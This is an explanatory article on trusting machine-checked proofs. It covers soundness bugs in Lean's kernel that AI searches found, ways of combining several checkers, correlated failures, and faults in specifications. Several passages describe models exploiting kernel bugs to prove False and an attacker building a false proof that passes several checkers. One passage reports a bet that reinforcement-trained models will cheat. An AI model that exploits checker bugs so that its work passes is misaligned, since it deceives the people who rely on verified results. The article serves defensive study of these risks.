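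The third fault was outside the kernel's logic, in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs alongside every compiled Lean program. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory so that it can free the object when none remain. The 32-bit counter could overflow, and the runtime might then free an object that the kernel was still using. Selsam's models found a way to turn this into a proof of False. The counter now stays at its limit once it gets there, so the runtime never frees that object.

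### Hardening the kernel

Lean's developers also added checks that fix no known bug but would prevent some faults from being used to prove False. The kernel used to accept the recursors it generated without checking them, but it now checks the type of each one and confirms that every computation rule returns a result of the right type. This would catch a recursor like the one in OpenAI's first exploit, whatever fault had produced it. The kernel also now rejects some irregular data types that Lean's earlier stages already rejected, so a program can no longer get them accepted by bypassing those stages.

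Another change limits the size of numbers. A short proof can describe an enormous number, for example as a power of a power, and make the kernel compute it. The kernel now rejects any number that takes more than 128 MB to store, which still allows more than 300 million decimal digits. The limit prevents a hostile proof from using unlimited time and memory. It also keeps the kernel's arithmetic within a commonly used range, where errors are more likely to have been found already. Users who need larger numbers can raise the limit.

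Lean's kernel uses GMP, a common arithmetic library, for large numbers. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean accept false results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had included version 6.1.2. Lean now requires 6.3.0 or later. A kernel that doesn't use GMP would catch such an error, which is a reason to prefer external checkers that share as little code as possible with the official kernel.

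The organisation behind Lean has promised to invest in more testing and more independent kernels. Breitner's lean-inductive-models, one result of this work, translates Lean's data types into simpler forms so that a checker with fewer rules can examine them.

### Comparing the counts

The number of soundness bugs found in a proof assistant depends on the search as well as the system, so it is not a reliable way to rank proof assistants. If a system has *N* bugs and a search has probability *p* of finding each one, the search will find *Np* on average. Seven bugs found in Rocq could mean that it had 10 and the search had a 70% chance of finding each, or that it had 70 and the chance was 10%. Stérin's better hints for Rocq probably raised *p*, but nobody knows by how much.

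A search that finds no bugs in a proof kernel is weak evidence that the kernel is sound. Brossard lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected by the Collatz bug. If he is right, the bug was already in Lean's official kernel in March, when Claude Opus 4.6 found no proof of False there. Later searches used newer models, and the Collatz case drew more people to the same code, so the rise from zero to eight finds in five months doesn't mean that the kernel got worse. After the fixes, it is presumably safer than it was in March.

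The eight bugs also differ in importance. The Collatz bug, the related failure to recognise propositions, and OpenAI's bug in the test for propositions could affect people who used the comparator with Lean's kernel. OpenAI's equality bug was similarly important because it was also in the kernel's logic and mattered for proofs from untrusted sources. The runtime bug required a machine with plenty of free memory. The remaining three did not affect users of the comparator, and one of those was in Lean's module system rather than its kernel.

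### How much belongs in a kernel

De Moura expects more such cases. Brossard quotes him as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". The cases so far partly support his call for several independent kernels. An up-to-date nanoda would have caught the Collatz proof and two of the three faults that OpenAI reported. But nanoda had the third fault too, and lean4lean had copied the Collatz bug. An external checker modeled on the official kernel may reproduce its mistakes.

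Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, focuses instead on the size of the kernel in his Machine Logic post on the Collatz case, *Why is it all in the kernel?* He says he doesn't wish to gloat, since researchers have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. In Isabelle's main logic and in HOL Light, a related proof assistant, the kernel has only a few basic rules. Code outside it builds data types and recursive functions from simpler objects and has to prove that they behave as intended. HOL Light's kernel is only a few hundred lines long. Lean's kernel, by contrast, has built-in rules for data types, including nested ones, and for computing with recursive functions. Slides by Broekhoff (2025) list several kernel extensions among the changes that came with Lean 4.

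At least three of the eight bugs involved Lean's built-in treatment of data types: the Collatz bug, a clash with names that the kernel uses internally for nested types, and the equality fault that corrupted a recursor. If that code had been outside the kernel and had to prove its own results, similar mistakes would most likely have made a proof fail instead of allowing a proof of False. Building data types into the kernel does let it evaluate programs quickly, and it keeps proof terms short because they needn't spell out every step of a computation. A small kernel would not have avoided all eight bugs, because one that ran on Lean's runtime would still have depended on the counter that overflowed.

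DeMillo and Lipton (2026) treat kernel size as a secondary matter in *The Industrialization of Noise*. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and that formal verification of programs lacks this process. They now argue that a checker only moves the need for trust to its own code and to the compiler and operating system beneath it. They also warn that one false lemma in a shared library could undermine everything that builds on it, and that the sheer number of machine-written proofs makes such a lemma harder to notice. They object to the claim on Lean's website that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", which is hard to defend after eight soundness bugs in a month.

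Some of their other points are weaker. They attribute nanoda's failure in the Collatz case to "shared architectural blind spots", but the two checkers had unrelated bugs. OpenAI's second fault would have been a better example. They also include the language model in what a reader has to trust, but a reader who controls the statement and the checker doesn't have to trust the model. The danger to shared libraries is real, but a library can be rechecked whenever somebody fixes a kernel, and a lemma that depended on the bug would then fail. Informal proofs offer no comparable way to find every result that relied on a particular mistake.

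Two specialists in formal methods have bet $256 on whether an AI-generated Lean proof will fool experts within a year. The one who bet that it will wins if somebody publishes a proof that passes the comparator but is flawed, either because it exploits a bug or because its statement is subtly wrong. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss the proof, and the flaw must stay hidden for at least 48 hours. The Collatz "disproof" would not have met the 48-hour condition if anybody had studied it closely from the start, since nobody seriously doubted that something was wrong with it.

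Both bettors expect more soundness bugs and expect some models to cheat. The one betting that a proof will fool the experts argues that companies will train models on Lean proofs, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He is unsure whether OpenAI found its three bugs by looking for them or because a model had exploited them during training. According to the release notes for Lean 4.34.0, they were found through adversarial testing, which suggests a deliberate search. His opponent, who reviews Lean code for a living, thinks such exploits are brittle. For instance, when someone writes the malformed data type from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean source, Lean reports an error before it reaches the kernel.

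## What to conclude when checkers disagree

A second checker can reveal a soundness bug in the first, but only if somebody notices that their answers differ and works out why. Most differences are harmless. A checker that runs out of time has found nothing wrong with the program, and two checkers that assume different arithmetic can both be right.

### Real and apparent conflicts

Solvers and model checkers examine a statement, while a kernel examines one particular proof of it. Between them they give four kinds of answer:

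- Proved: the statement is true. A kernel gives this answer when it accepts a proof.
- Refuted: the statement is false, usually with a counterexample.
- Rejected: the submitted proof breaks a rule. The statement may still be true.
- No verdict: the checker ran out of time, crashed, declined the task or answered "unknown".

Results of "proved" and "refuted" contradict each other only if they concern the same statement under the same assumptions. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, one of them has probably applied the rules wrongly, but the disagreement doesn't show that the statement is false.

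In November 2026, 27 of the 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena accepted a large proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, six declined it and two ran out of time. The remaining checker, lean4lean, rejected it after 76 seconds. The Arena lists the proof as valid, and its page *Checker "lean4lean"* records six other valid tests that lean4lean rejected, so the rejection is probably a failure of completeness.

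A reported rejection can also be a crash, because the Arena reports every kind of failure by nanoda as "rejected", according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*. Sometimes the rules allow either answer. Lean's official kernel and nanoda gave opposite verdicts on five of the Arena's 30 corner cases, none of which has any known effect on soundness.

| Verdicts | Real conflict? | Evidence to ask for | Conclusion |
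|---|---|---|---|
| Proved, proved | No | A certificate, and a list of the code and assumptions the checkers share | Accept, unless both could have made the same mistake |
| Proved, refuted | Yes, if the assumptions match | The assumptions, then a run of the program on the counterexample, then a replay of the certificate in a kernel | Reject if the run breaks the specification. Otherwise wait for an explanation |
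| Proved, no verdict | No | A certificate to replay in a kernel | Accept if the replay succeeds |
| Refuted, refuted | No | A run of the program on each counterexample | Reject if either run breaks the specification |
| Refuted, no verdict | No | A run of the program on the counterexample | Reject if the run breaks the specification |
| No verdict from either | No | More time, an extra lemma or smaller obligations | Nothing follows |
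| One kernel accepts a proof, another rejects it | Yes, about the proof | The step that the second kernel rejects | Wait until somebody explains the difference |

When one checker proves a statement and another refutes it, the easiest first step is to compare their assumptions. For the original midpoint calculation in binary search, the verdict depends on whether the checker assumes unbounded or 32-bit integers. The receiver of the code needs the verdict based on the integers the program will use when it runs.

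If the assumptions match, the receiver can run the program on the counterexample. If the run violates the specification, the program is incorrect even if another checker accepted a proof of it, and anyone can repeat the run to confirm this. A run without a violation is less conclusive, because the counterexample may describe a state that no run reaches.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that tools in this annual competition had to supply witnesses for the counterexamples they found, so that the organisers could tell which tool was right when tools disagreed. A tool that finds no counterexample doesn't yet have to supply a proof, though the organisers hope to require one eventually. Until then, the witness rule won't reveal the mistake if two tools both wrongly answer that a property holds.

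### Verification witnesses

SV-COMP, the main competition for software verifiers, also requires evidence when a tool reports that a program is correct. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) explains that SV-COMP and its hardware counterpart require verifiers to produce witnesses, which separate programs called validators check. A violation witness describes a path through the program that breaks the specification. A correctness witness records the main ideas of a proof, typically the loop invariants.

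For the faulty binary search, a violation witness could consist of an array with 2³⁰ + 1 different elements, a search for the last one, and the branch taken on each pass. The validator follows only this path until the sum overflows. For the repaired program, a correctness witness could contain the invariant. The validator still has to prove the obligations for the loop, but it doesn't have to find the invariant.

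*SV-LIB 1.0* (2025) defines a common format for verification tasks and makes validation a special case of verification. A witness is a list of commands that combine with the original task to form another task in the same format, so any verifier that reads the format can serve as a validator. The specification also recommends that a witness include the names of the input files and of the tool that produced it. This makes it easy to see when two tools have reached different verdicts because they read different files.

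A failed validation is inconclusive. The program may be correct even if the invariant in its correctness witness is wrong, or the invariant may be correct but too hard for the validator to prove. A successful validation can also be wrong, because if the verifier and validator implement a rule of C in the same wrong way, they can both approve an incorrect program. Researchers are still debating formats for correctness witnesses, and *Validating Concurrent Correctness Witnesses with Ghosts by Thread-Modular Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2026) is one attempt to handle concurrent programs.

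### Three ways to combine verdicts

Anyone who routinely runs several checkers needs a fixed rule for when to accept a statement. Suppose there are three checkers, each of which wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 false statements and proves 90% of true ones. Assume for now that their successes and errors are independent.

| Rule | Accepts a false statement if | How often | True statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
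| Any one suffices | At least one checker errs | About 3 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Majority | At least two err | About 3 in 1,000,000 | 97.2% |
| All must accept | All three err | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 72.9% |

Solver portfolios run several solvers on the same obligation and usually accept a proof from any one of them. Each added solver helps prove more obligations but also brings its own soundness bugs. Why3 users work this way, as in the 32-bit binary search that CVC5 and Alt-Ergo verified between them. Danial and Khan ran Why3 with Alt-Ergo alone. In ten attempts, their model never produced a bubble sort that Alt-Ergo verified, and the last attempt ended in a timeout. The timeout doesn't show that the program was wrong, and another solver might have proved it.

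An older version of a solver is in effect another member of the portfolio. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code for memory operations that he had proved correct in SPARK seven years earlier. The latest prover could not complete the proof, although the code had not changed. He treated the failed checks as missing verdicts, not as refutations. The usual remedies for a missing verdict are longer time limits and extra assertions to guide the prover. An AI agent made the repairs in about an hour and later got the proof to pass with time limits of 120 seconds instead of 600. Ochem is an executive at AdaCore, which develops the SPARK tools, so he has an interest in showing that such repairs are easy.

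His reading was reasonable, since new versions of a prover often search differently. But a proof can also stop working because it relied on a soundness bug that has since been fixed. A new proof rules this out, and a longer time limit may be enough to find one. Ochem also points out that SPARK can check a proof's assertions while the program runs on test inputs, which gives some protection if the prover is wrong.

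Requiring every checker to accept has the opposite effect. A false statement gets through only if all the checkers err, but the system can't accept a valid proof that any one of them can't handle. A receiver who required both Lean's official kernel and lean4lean to accept would have rejected the valid proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. Ignoring checkers that give no verdict would soften the rule, but an attacker could then keep a strict checker from giving a verdict by using a feature it doesn't support or by making the proof too large for it to finish.

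With proof certificates, a receiver can use both rules in turn. Any solver may find the proof, and every kernel must then accept it. The system still benefits from each solver's strengths, but a soundness bug in a solver can cause a wrong acceptance only if every kernel also accepts the faulty proof.

A single confirmed counterexample should outweigh any number of proofs. Majority voting ignores the evidence behind each verdict. Suppose two verifiers model integers as unbounded and prove that the original midpoint calculation is safe, while a third models them as 32-bit and finds an array that crashes the program. A majority vote would accept the program, even though anyone can confirm the crash by running it on that array.

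### Programs that fail together

Voting comes from a method for building reliable software called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the output most of them agree on. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that researchers first proposed this in 1978 and that its cost largely confined it to safety-critical systems. A vote makes sense in an aircraft's control system, which has to act at once, but when proof checkers disagree, there is usually time to investigate before accepting the proof.

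Both voting and the rule that all must accept depend on checkers making different mistakes. Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept 1 false statement in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false statement with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. If a tenth of each checker's errors are shared with the other, the probability is:

0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001, or about 1 in 10,000

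Almost all of the probability that both checkers are wrong comes from errors they share, so a third checker with the same shared errors would hardly help. The probability would be within a factor of two of 1 in a million only if the checkers shared no more than about a thousandth of their errors.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 versions of a program written independently from one specification, and each version went through a million automated tests, as Ganssle recounts. Even programs that fail independently sometimes fail on the same test by chance. If each of the 27 failed on 1 test in 1,000, two or more would fail together on about 345 of a million tests. Knight and Leveson compared their results with a probabilistic model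 that assumed independence and rejected the model at the 99% confidence level, but they limited this conclusion to the particular problem their programmers had solved.

Programs can fail on the same input without sharing any code, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails independently on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all inputs, or 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 1,000,000 if their failures were independent across all inputs. *Lean4Lean* (2024) suggests why this could happen in proof kernels, where soundness bugs tend to occur in places the developer did not consider that something could go wrong. Another developer may well overlook the same case.

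Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) also notes that correlated failures don't by themselves make several versions useless. In the example above, two checkers with shared errors are still ten times as reliable as one.

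Developers can't easily measure how far checkers fall short of independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence where the required reliability is extremely high. Showing with 95% confidence that two checkers both accept fewer than one in a million false statements would require testing them on about three million false statements without a joint error, but the Lean Kernel Arena has only 97 invalid proofs.

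Language models have made it much easier to write additional versions of a program, but versions written by similar models may contain similar mistakes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) sets out to measure this for twelve models on 224 problems in five programming languages, and says that earlier research on generated code had not addressed it. Until someone measures this for proof checkers, a receiver has little reason to count two kernels written by the same model as independent.

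### When an attacker chooses the proof

The calculations so far treat errors as accidental, but a malicious author can search for one. If the receiver requires every checker to accept, the author needs only one false proof that they all accept, so the risk depends on whether such a proof exists and how hard it is to find.

The distinction affects how much people can trust proofs that nobody can read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" in the result. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that kernels written in several programming languages allow cross-checking, "since a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another".

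Lean's recent history only partly supports this claim. According to Lean's notes for versions 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026) and 4.34.0, nanoda had one of five soundness bugs found in the official kernel or its runtime, the faulty test for propositions that OpenAI reported. If one in five is typical, the claim is true of most bugs, but the two kernels still share far too many to count as independent. Five bugs are also a small sample, and they were found because people were searching for them.

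The record is somewhat better for an attacker. For two of the five bugs, both kernels accepted a false proof, at least for a time. One of these was the Collatz "disproof", which also exploited a separate bug in an older nanoda. An attacker can't combine just any two bugs, because each kernel checks the whole proof and will normally reject the part that exploits the other's bug. The Collatz bug was unusually easy to combine with another because the official kernel left part of the proof unchecked. Lean (2026) warns in its notes for version 4.32.2 that an attacker could fill that part with whatever a bug in another checker would let through.

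Errors also cluster in the Arena's results. Nine of its 36 checkers accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs, and six of the nine accepted the same one. There were 29 false acceptances in all. If they had fallen on the tests at random, the chance of six or more coinciding on any one test would have been below 1 in 100,000. Sixteen of the 29 were on five tests that concern nested data types, the same area as the Collatz bug.

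A panel of those six checkers and any five others would accept the invalid proof by majority vote. One of the six is written in Vow, a new programming language meant for AI agents. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes this checker's design as guaranteeing that any proof it accepts is valid, but the checker accepted two of the invalid proofs.

The danger to careful users is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many of the checkers are experimental, and nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel each rejected all 97 invalid proofs. But an established kernel can pass more easily when the tests include faults that its developers have already fixed.

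### What a second checker is still good for

A second kernel makes a false proof harder to build, even for an attacker. The attacker has to find a single proof that gets past both kernels, and that proof stops working as soon as somebody fixes either one. In its account of the Collatz case, which skybrian quotes, the Lean team concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, but only for users who keep both kernels up to date.

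The benefit of using several checkers depends on how different their kernels are, and the number of listed checkers overstates that difference. The Arena lists kefir and kefir-wasm separately, although both come from the same version of the same source code. The experimental checker sonanoda began as a copy of nanoda (Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*). Even lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation", according to its Arena entry.

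Rechecking accepted proofs after each checker update adds further protection, because an attacker can test a proof on every public checker before submitting it, but not on future versions. If only the updated kernel's result changes, the new disagreement identifies the proof and the update to investigate. Rechecking need not take long. By the Arena's measure of computing time, the official kernel checks all of Mathlib in 33.7 minutes, and the fastest of the other checkers does so in 63 seconds.

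## Whether the specification says what was meant

Suppose a user wants a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, but the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. Solvers and kernels would correctly accept a proof that it does. The specification also needs to require that the output be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same elements the same number of times.

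A specification for sorting might require that the output contain the same items as the input and be in ascending order. For whole numbers these two requirements are enough, because a list of numbers has only one ascending arrangement. But if the user wants to sort emails by date and two emails have the same date, the specification allows either order, so an inbox that swaps them at every refresh still meets the specification. Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wanted, which no checker can work out from the specification.

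### Four kinds of fault

| Fault | Definition | Example for sorting | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | It permits results that the user doesn't want | The output is in ascending order | A function that returns an empty list passes |
| Vacuous | No input satisfies its assumptions | Precondition: the list *a* is not empty, and *a*[*i*] ≠ *a*[*j*] for all indices *i* and *j* | Every function passes |
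| Contradictory | For some permitted input, no output satisfies its requirements | The output is a permutation of the input, and each element is smaller than the next | No function that returns an answer for [2, 2] passes |
| Wrong model | It describes data or surroundings that differ from the real ones | The model assumes that any two elements are comparable, but the real data include NaN, a floating-point value that is neither smaller than, equal to nor larger than any number | The proof holds in the model, but the real output may be out of order |

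In the vacuous example, the author meant that no two elements are equal but forgot to require that *i* and *j* differ. When *i* = *j*, the condition becomes *a*[*i*] ≠ *a*[*i*], which is never true.

The contradictory example comes from writing < instead of ≤. This fault usually does the least harm, because the proof of a correct program fails and the author looks for the cause. Under partial correctness, though, a function that runs forever on [2, 2] could still pass.

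A weak specification can look thorough. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* examines a specification that someone wrote with AI in Alloy, a language for modelling software designs. The specification defines a data import as permissible if the policy allows unsigned data or the data is signed. It then asserts that an import is not permissible if the policy forbids unsigned data and the data is unsigned. This assertion follows from the definition alone, so checking it doesn't show whether the program enforces the rule.

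### Checks on the specification

A solver can check whether any input satisfies the precondition. For the vacuous example, it would report that no list does. However, finding one satisfying input is only weak evidence that the precondition is right. If the author had not excluded empty lists, the solver would have found that the empty list qualifies, since it has no indices to compare, and the mistake would have gone unnoticed. Asking the solver for a list of at least two elements would expose it.

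Authors can also test a specification on known inputs and outputs. For the input [3, 1, 2], a sorting specification should accept [1, 2, 3] and reject [], [1, 2] and [3, 1, 2]. The specification that requires only ascending order fails this test because it accepts []. The one with < in place of ≤ passes, because its fault shows only when the input has a repeated number. Like tests of programs, these tests cover only the cases somebody thought of.

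Another check is to change the program and see whether the proof fails. If a sorting function still verifies after somebody makes it drop the last element, the specification is too weak. A failed proof is less informative, because the change may only have broken a hint that the solver needed. Real bugs are especially useful for this check, which is why Google DeepMind put two old ones back into Signal's code. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests* presents similar cases from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, where a formal specification distinguishes the buggy code from its later fix but the project's own tests do not.

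Finally, two people can write specifications independently and have a solver compare them. If *P* is the precondition and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the two postconditions, the solver tries to prove that:

for all *x* and *y*, *P*(*x*) ⇒ (*S*₁(*x*, *y*) ⇔ *S*₂(*x*, *y*))

If one author wrote < and the other wrote ≤, the solver can return the input [2, 2] with the output [2, 2] as a case where their specifications differ, and a person can decide which author was right. Agreement between the specifications is weaker evidence, because both authors may have misread an ambiguous request in the same way. These checks are unlikely to reveal a wrong model of the real system unless the test cases come from that system.

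### Clover and its successors

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these ideas in an automatic filter. The filter takes a program's code, its annotations (the contract and loop invariants) and a description in ordinary language, and checks each pair in both directions. One of the six checks is an ordinary proof. In the other five, GPT-4 reconstructs one component from another, and Clover compares the result with the original.

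| Direction | What happens | How Clover compares |
|---|---|---|
| Code to annotations | Dafny tries to verify the code | Formal proof |
| Annotations to code | GPT-4 writes new code | Both versions run on sample inputs |
| Description to annotations | GPT-4 writes new annotations | Dafny tries to prove them equivalent |
| Annotations to description | GPT-4 writes a new description | GPT-4 judges whether the meaning is the same |
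| Description to code | GPT-4 writes new code | Both versions run on sample inputs |
| Code to description | GPT-4 writes a new description | GPT-4 judges whether the meaning is the same |

Suppose the code sorts correctly and the description is "sort the list", but the annotations require only ascending order. Dafny verifies the code. The second check might also pass, because GPT-4 can infer the purpose of the weak annotations and write an ordinary sorting function from them. Clover makes this inference harder by hiding the function's name from GPT-4 at this step. The third check should still catch the fault. GPT-4 would probably include the permutation requirement when writing annotations from the description, and Dafny could not prove these equivalent to the weak ones.

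Clover accepted 87% of the correct programs in a set its developers had written and rejected all the deliberately incorrect ones. In MBPP-DFY-50, an existing set written by people, it accepted 89% of the correct programs and found six incorrect ones. These were textbook exercises, so the results don't show that Clover would reject every faulty program in larger software. Clover also assumes that the description is detailed enough to determine one result for each input. If the description is wrong, all three components can agree on something the user doesn't want.

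Later benchmarks tested models on the same problem in stricter ways. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) review several in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* In CLEVER, a model has to write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden reference, and then write a program and prove that it meets the specification. They report a 0.621% success rate for this, which corresponds to one of the 161 tasks. VERINA tests code, specifications and proofs separately but still relies on reference specifications. VeriEquivBench needs no reference and measures whether Dafny can prove a model's code and specification equivalent on 2,389 problems. As with Clover, a model that misunderstands the task could get both wrong in the same way.

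### How well models write specifications

Yang and colleagues wanted to measure the quality of specifications without requiring such difficult proofs. They gave six models 164 small programming tasks, each with a description and a working program, and asked for specifications in Rocq. One task is to sort only the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leave the others in place. Its specification has three parts:

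- The output is a permutation of the input.
- Every element at a position not divisible by 3 is unchanged.
- The elements at positions divisible by 3 are in ascending order.

For [5, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 2], the only output that qualifies is [2, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 5].

The researchers tested each specification on correct pairs of inputs and outputs, about 756 per task on average. For each pair, a model had to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts it. They also made ten incorrect outputs per task by altering the working program. The same model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote the proofs for all the specifications in this table:

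| Author of the specifications | Specifications that compile | Proved to accept every correct pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.5% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| Human experts | Not given | 30.5% |

In the last row, experts had written and cross-reviewed the specifications, yet Gemini could complete the proofs for only 50 of the 164. Its own specifications passed in 46 cases. The low scores therefore reflect the difficulty of the proofs as much as the quality of the specifications. If each of 756 proofs succeeded independently 99.8% of the time, a perfect specification would pass them all only about 22% of the time. Real proofs for one task resemble one another, so they aren't independent, but the example shows how a small failure rate per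 proof can make passing all of them unlikely.

No specification that passed the tests on correct pairs failed the tests on incorrect outputs. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that specifications that pass are usually precise, at least for simple programs. But the test on incorrect outputs was lenient. A model first judged whether the specification accepted the incorrect output, and attempted a proof only if it thought it did. A wrong judgement could therefore have let a weak specification through. Many specifications did not compile, which was the most common problem. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer such errors.

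### Valid proofs about the wrong game

A wrong model is harder to detect than a logical error, because the specification, program and proof can be consistent with one another. Pan, Yuan and colleagues studied this in *Algebraic World Model* (2026), using ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games that don't reveal their rules. Their system works out the rules by playing and writes them as Lean definitions, which are its model of the game. It then proves which levels it can win.

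In one game, where moves use up a budget, the researchers built two levels that cannot be won. The minimum budgets needed to win were 19 and 36, and the levels allowed 18 and 35. In all six runs, three for each level, the system produced a proof that the level was impossible under its learned rules, and Lean's kernel accepted it. But in two runs the system overestimated the minimum budget, at 20 and 47. In the first of these, it had not discovered that a block can collect fuel by growing over it. Its rules implied that a budget of 19 was too small, which is false in the real game.

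The researchers then told the system only that a lower-cost win existed. It went back to the game, corrected the faulty rules and proved the right costs. Another run had the right cost from the start, but its rules let the block collect fuel in places where the real game does not, so its proof did not apply to the game.

Pan and colleagues planted errors in three learned models to find out which mistakes their procedure could detect. They compared a Python certificate checker with Lean's kernel plus a separate audit of the theorem statements.

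| Planted error | Python checker | Lean and audit |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid proof certificate | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Python and Lean versions of the model differ | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Reversed bound | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Vacuous theorem | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong rule in the model | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Wrong goal or version of the model | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The audit found the six vacuous theorems. Some had premises that nothing could satisfy, and others had no starting states, but their proofs were valid, so the kernel accepted them. A comparator, which catches deliberate alterations, could also catch a wrong goal or version if the receiver had the right statement to compare. But no check of the proof or statement could have revealed the 18 wrong rules, because the evidence against them was in the game. The numbers are small and the researchers chose the errors, so the perfect scores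 may not hold for other mistakes.

A proof can still help people decide what to test. In a further experiment, the researchers planted one wrong rule at a time and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a move that the model predicted incorrectly. It succeeded in 17 of 63 runs, and in 32 when it also received a list of the rules that the proof relied on. Telling it which rule was wrong helped only slightly more than the list, with 35 successes.

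### Finding bugs when nobody has written the rule

Most existing software has no formal specification, so anyone who wants to verify it has to infer what it should do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about its behavior. The researchers call these rules invariants, but they are specifications, not loop invariants. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports that the researchers tested four methods with Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known bugs. Nine came from the database SQLite and the rest from three libraries that handle images or compressed data.

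The model received the source code in both settings, and in one it also received the rule that the bug broke. Informal correctness proofs are arguments in ordinary language that the code obeys a rule, and a step that fails can point to a bug. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of particular values to explore many inputs at once. A bug counted as found if the model supplied an input on which the original code and the repaired code behaved differently.

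| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution guided by the model | 0 | 2 confirmed by the engine, of 13 found while reading the code |
| Fuzzing assisted by the model | 0 | 1 |

With informal proofs, the same model found 13 more bugs when given the rule, and it still found every bug it had found without the rule. If the rule made no difference and the bugs were independent, the chance of all 13 changes going in this direction would be 1 in 8,192. This suggests that the model was much better at checking code against a rule than at working out the rule. Anthropic's researchers also list forming the hypothesis from source code alone as a remaining challenge.

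Their search for new bugs supports the same conclusion. Using informal proofs, they found more than 100 bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier and several dozen type-safety problems in the Rust compiler. Both programs can be checked against an unusually clear rule, because they are supposed to reject certain kinds of unsafe code.

Supplying the rule gave the model more help than a specification normally would. A full specification for SQLite would contain many rules, most of which the code obeys. The researchers supplied the rule that the code broke, which also told the model roughly where to look. Nobody checked the informal proofs by machine. The scoring confirmed that an input triggered the bug, and the researchers assumed that the reasoning behind it was correct. A model could therefore do well on this test and still be unable to write a formal proof that code without the bug is correct. The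 bugs also came from only four projects, so they can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Memorisation may have raised some of the scores. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten that had become public by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 that became public later. In code review without the rule, the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs, including five of the nine that no model had recalled and ten of the other 12. The difference may be due to memory, or the nine may be harder to find. Memory alone can't easily explain why the supplied rule helped so much, since the model had the same training with and without the rule. However, the rule may have prompted the model to remember a bug.

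The poor results for fuzzing may also depend on the set-up. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a system in which a language model writes inferred rules into the code as assertions. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that bring the program closer to violating them. The system found between 34% and 370% more bugs than other AI agents on two benchmarks. A fuzzer can help find logic bugs if it can detect when a rule is broken, but the rules still have to be right.

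### Reading the specification instead of the code

Replacing code review with proof, as Kleppmann would prefer, saves effort only if the specification is easier to read than the program. For sorting, it clearly is. The output must be in order and contain exactly the same elements as the input, whether the function has ten lines or several hundred heavily optimised ones. A reader who understands these two requirements doesn't have to read either program.

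June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof, warn that specifications written by AI can create a false sense of security. Even a short specification may take an expert to understand, and an error can be a single character, such as < in place of ≤. Experts needed several person-weeks to write the 164 Rocq specifications. If that was four 40-hour weeks, each specification took about an hour, although the programs were small exercises.

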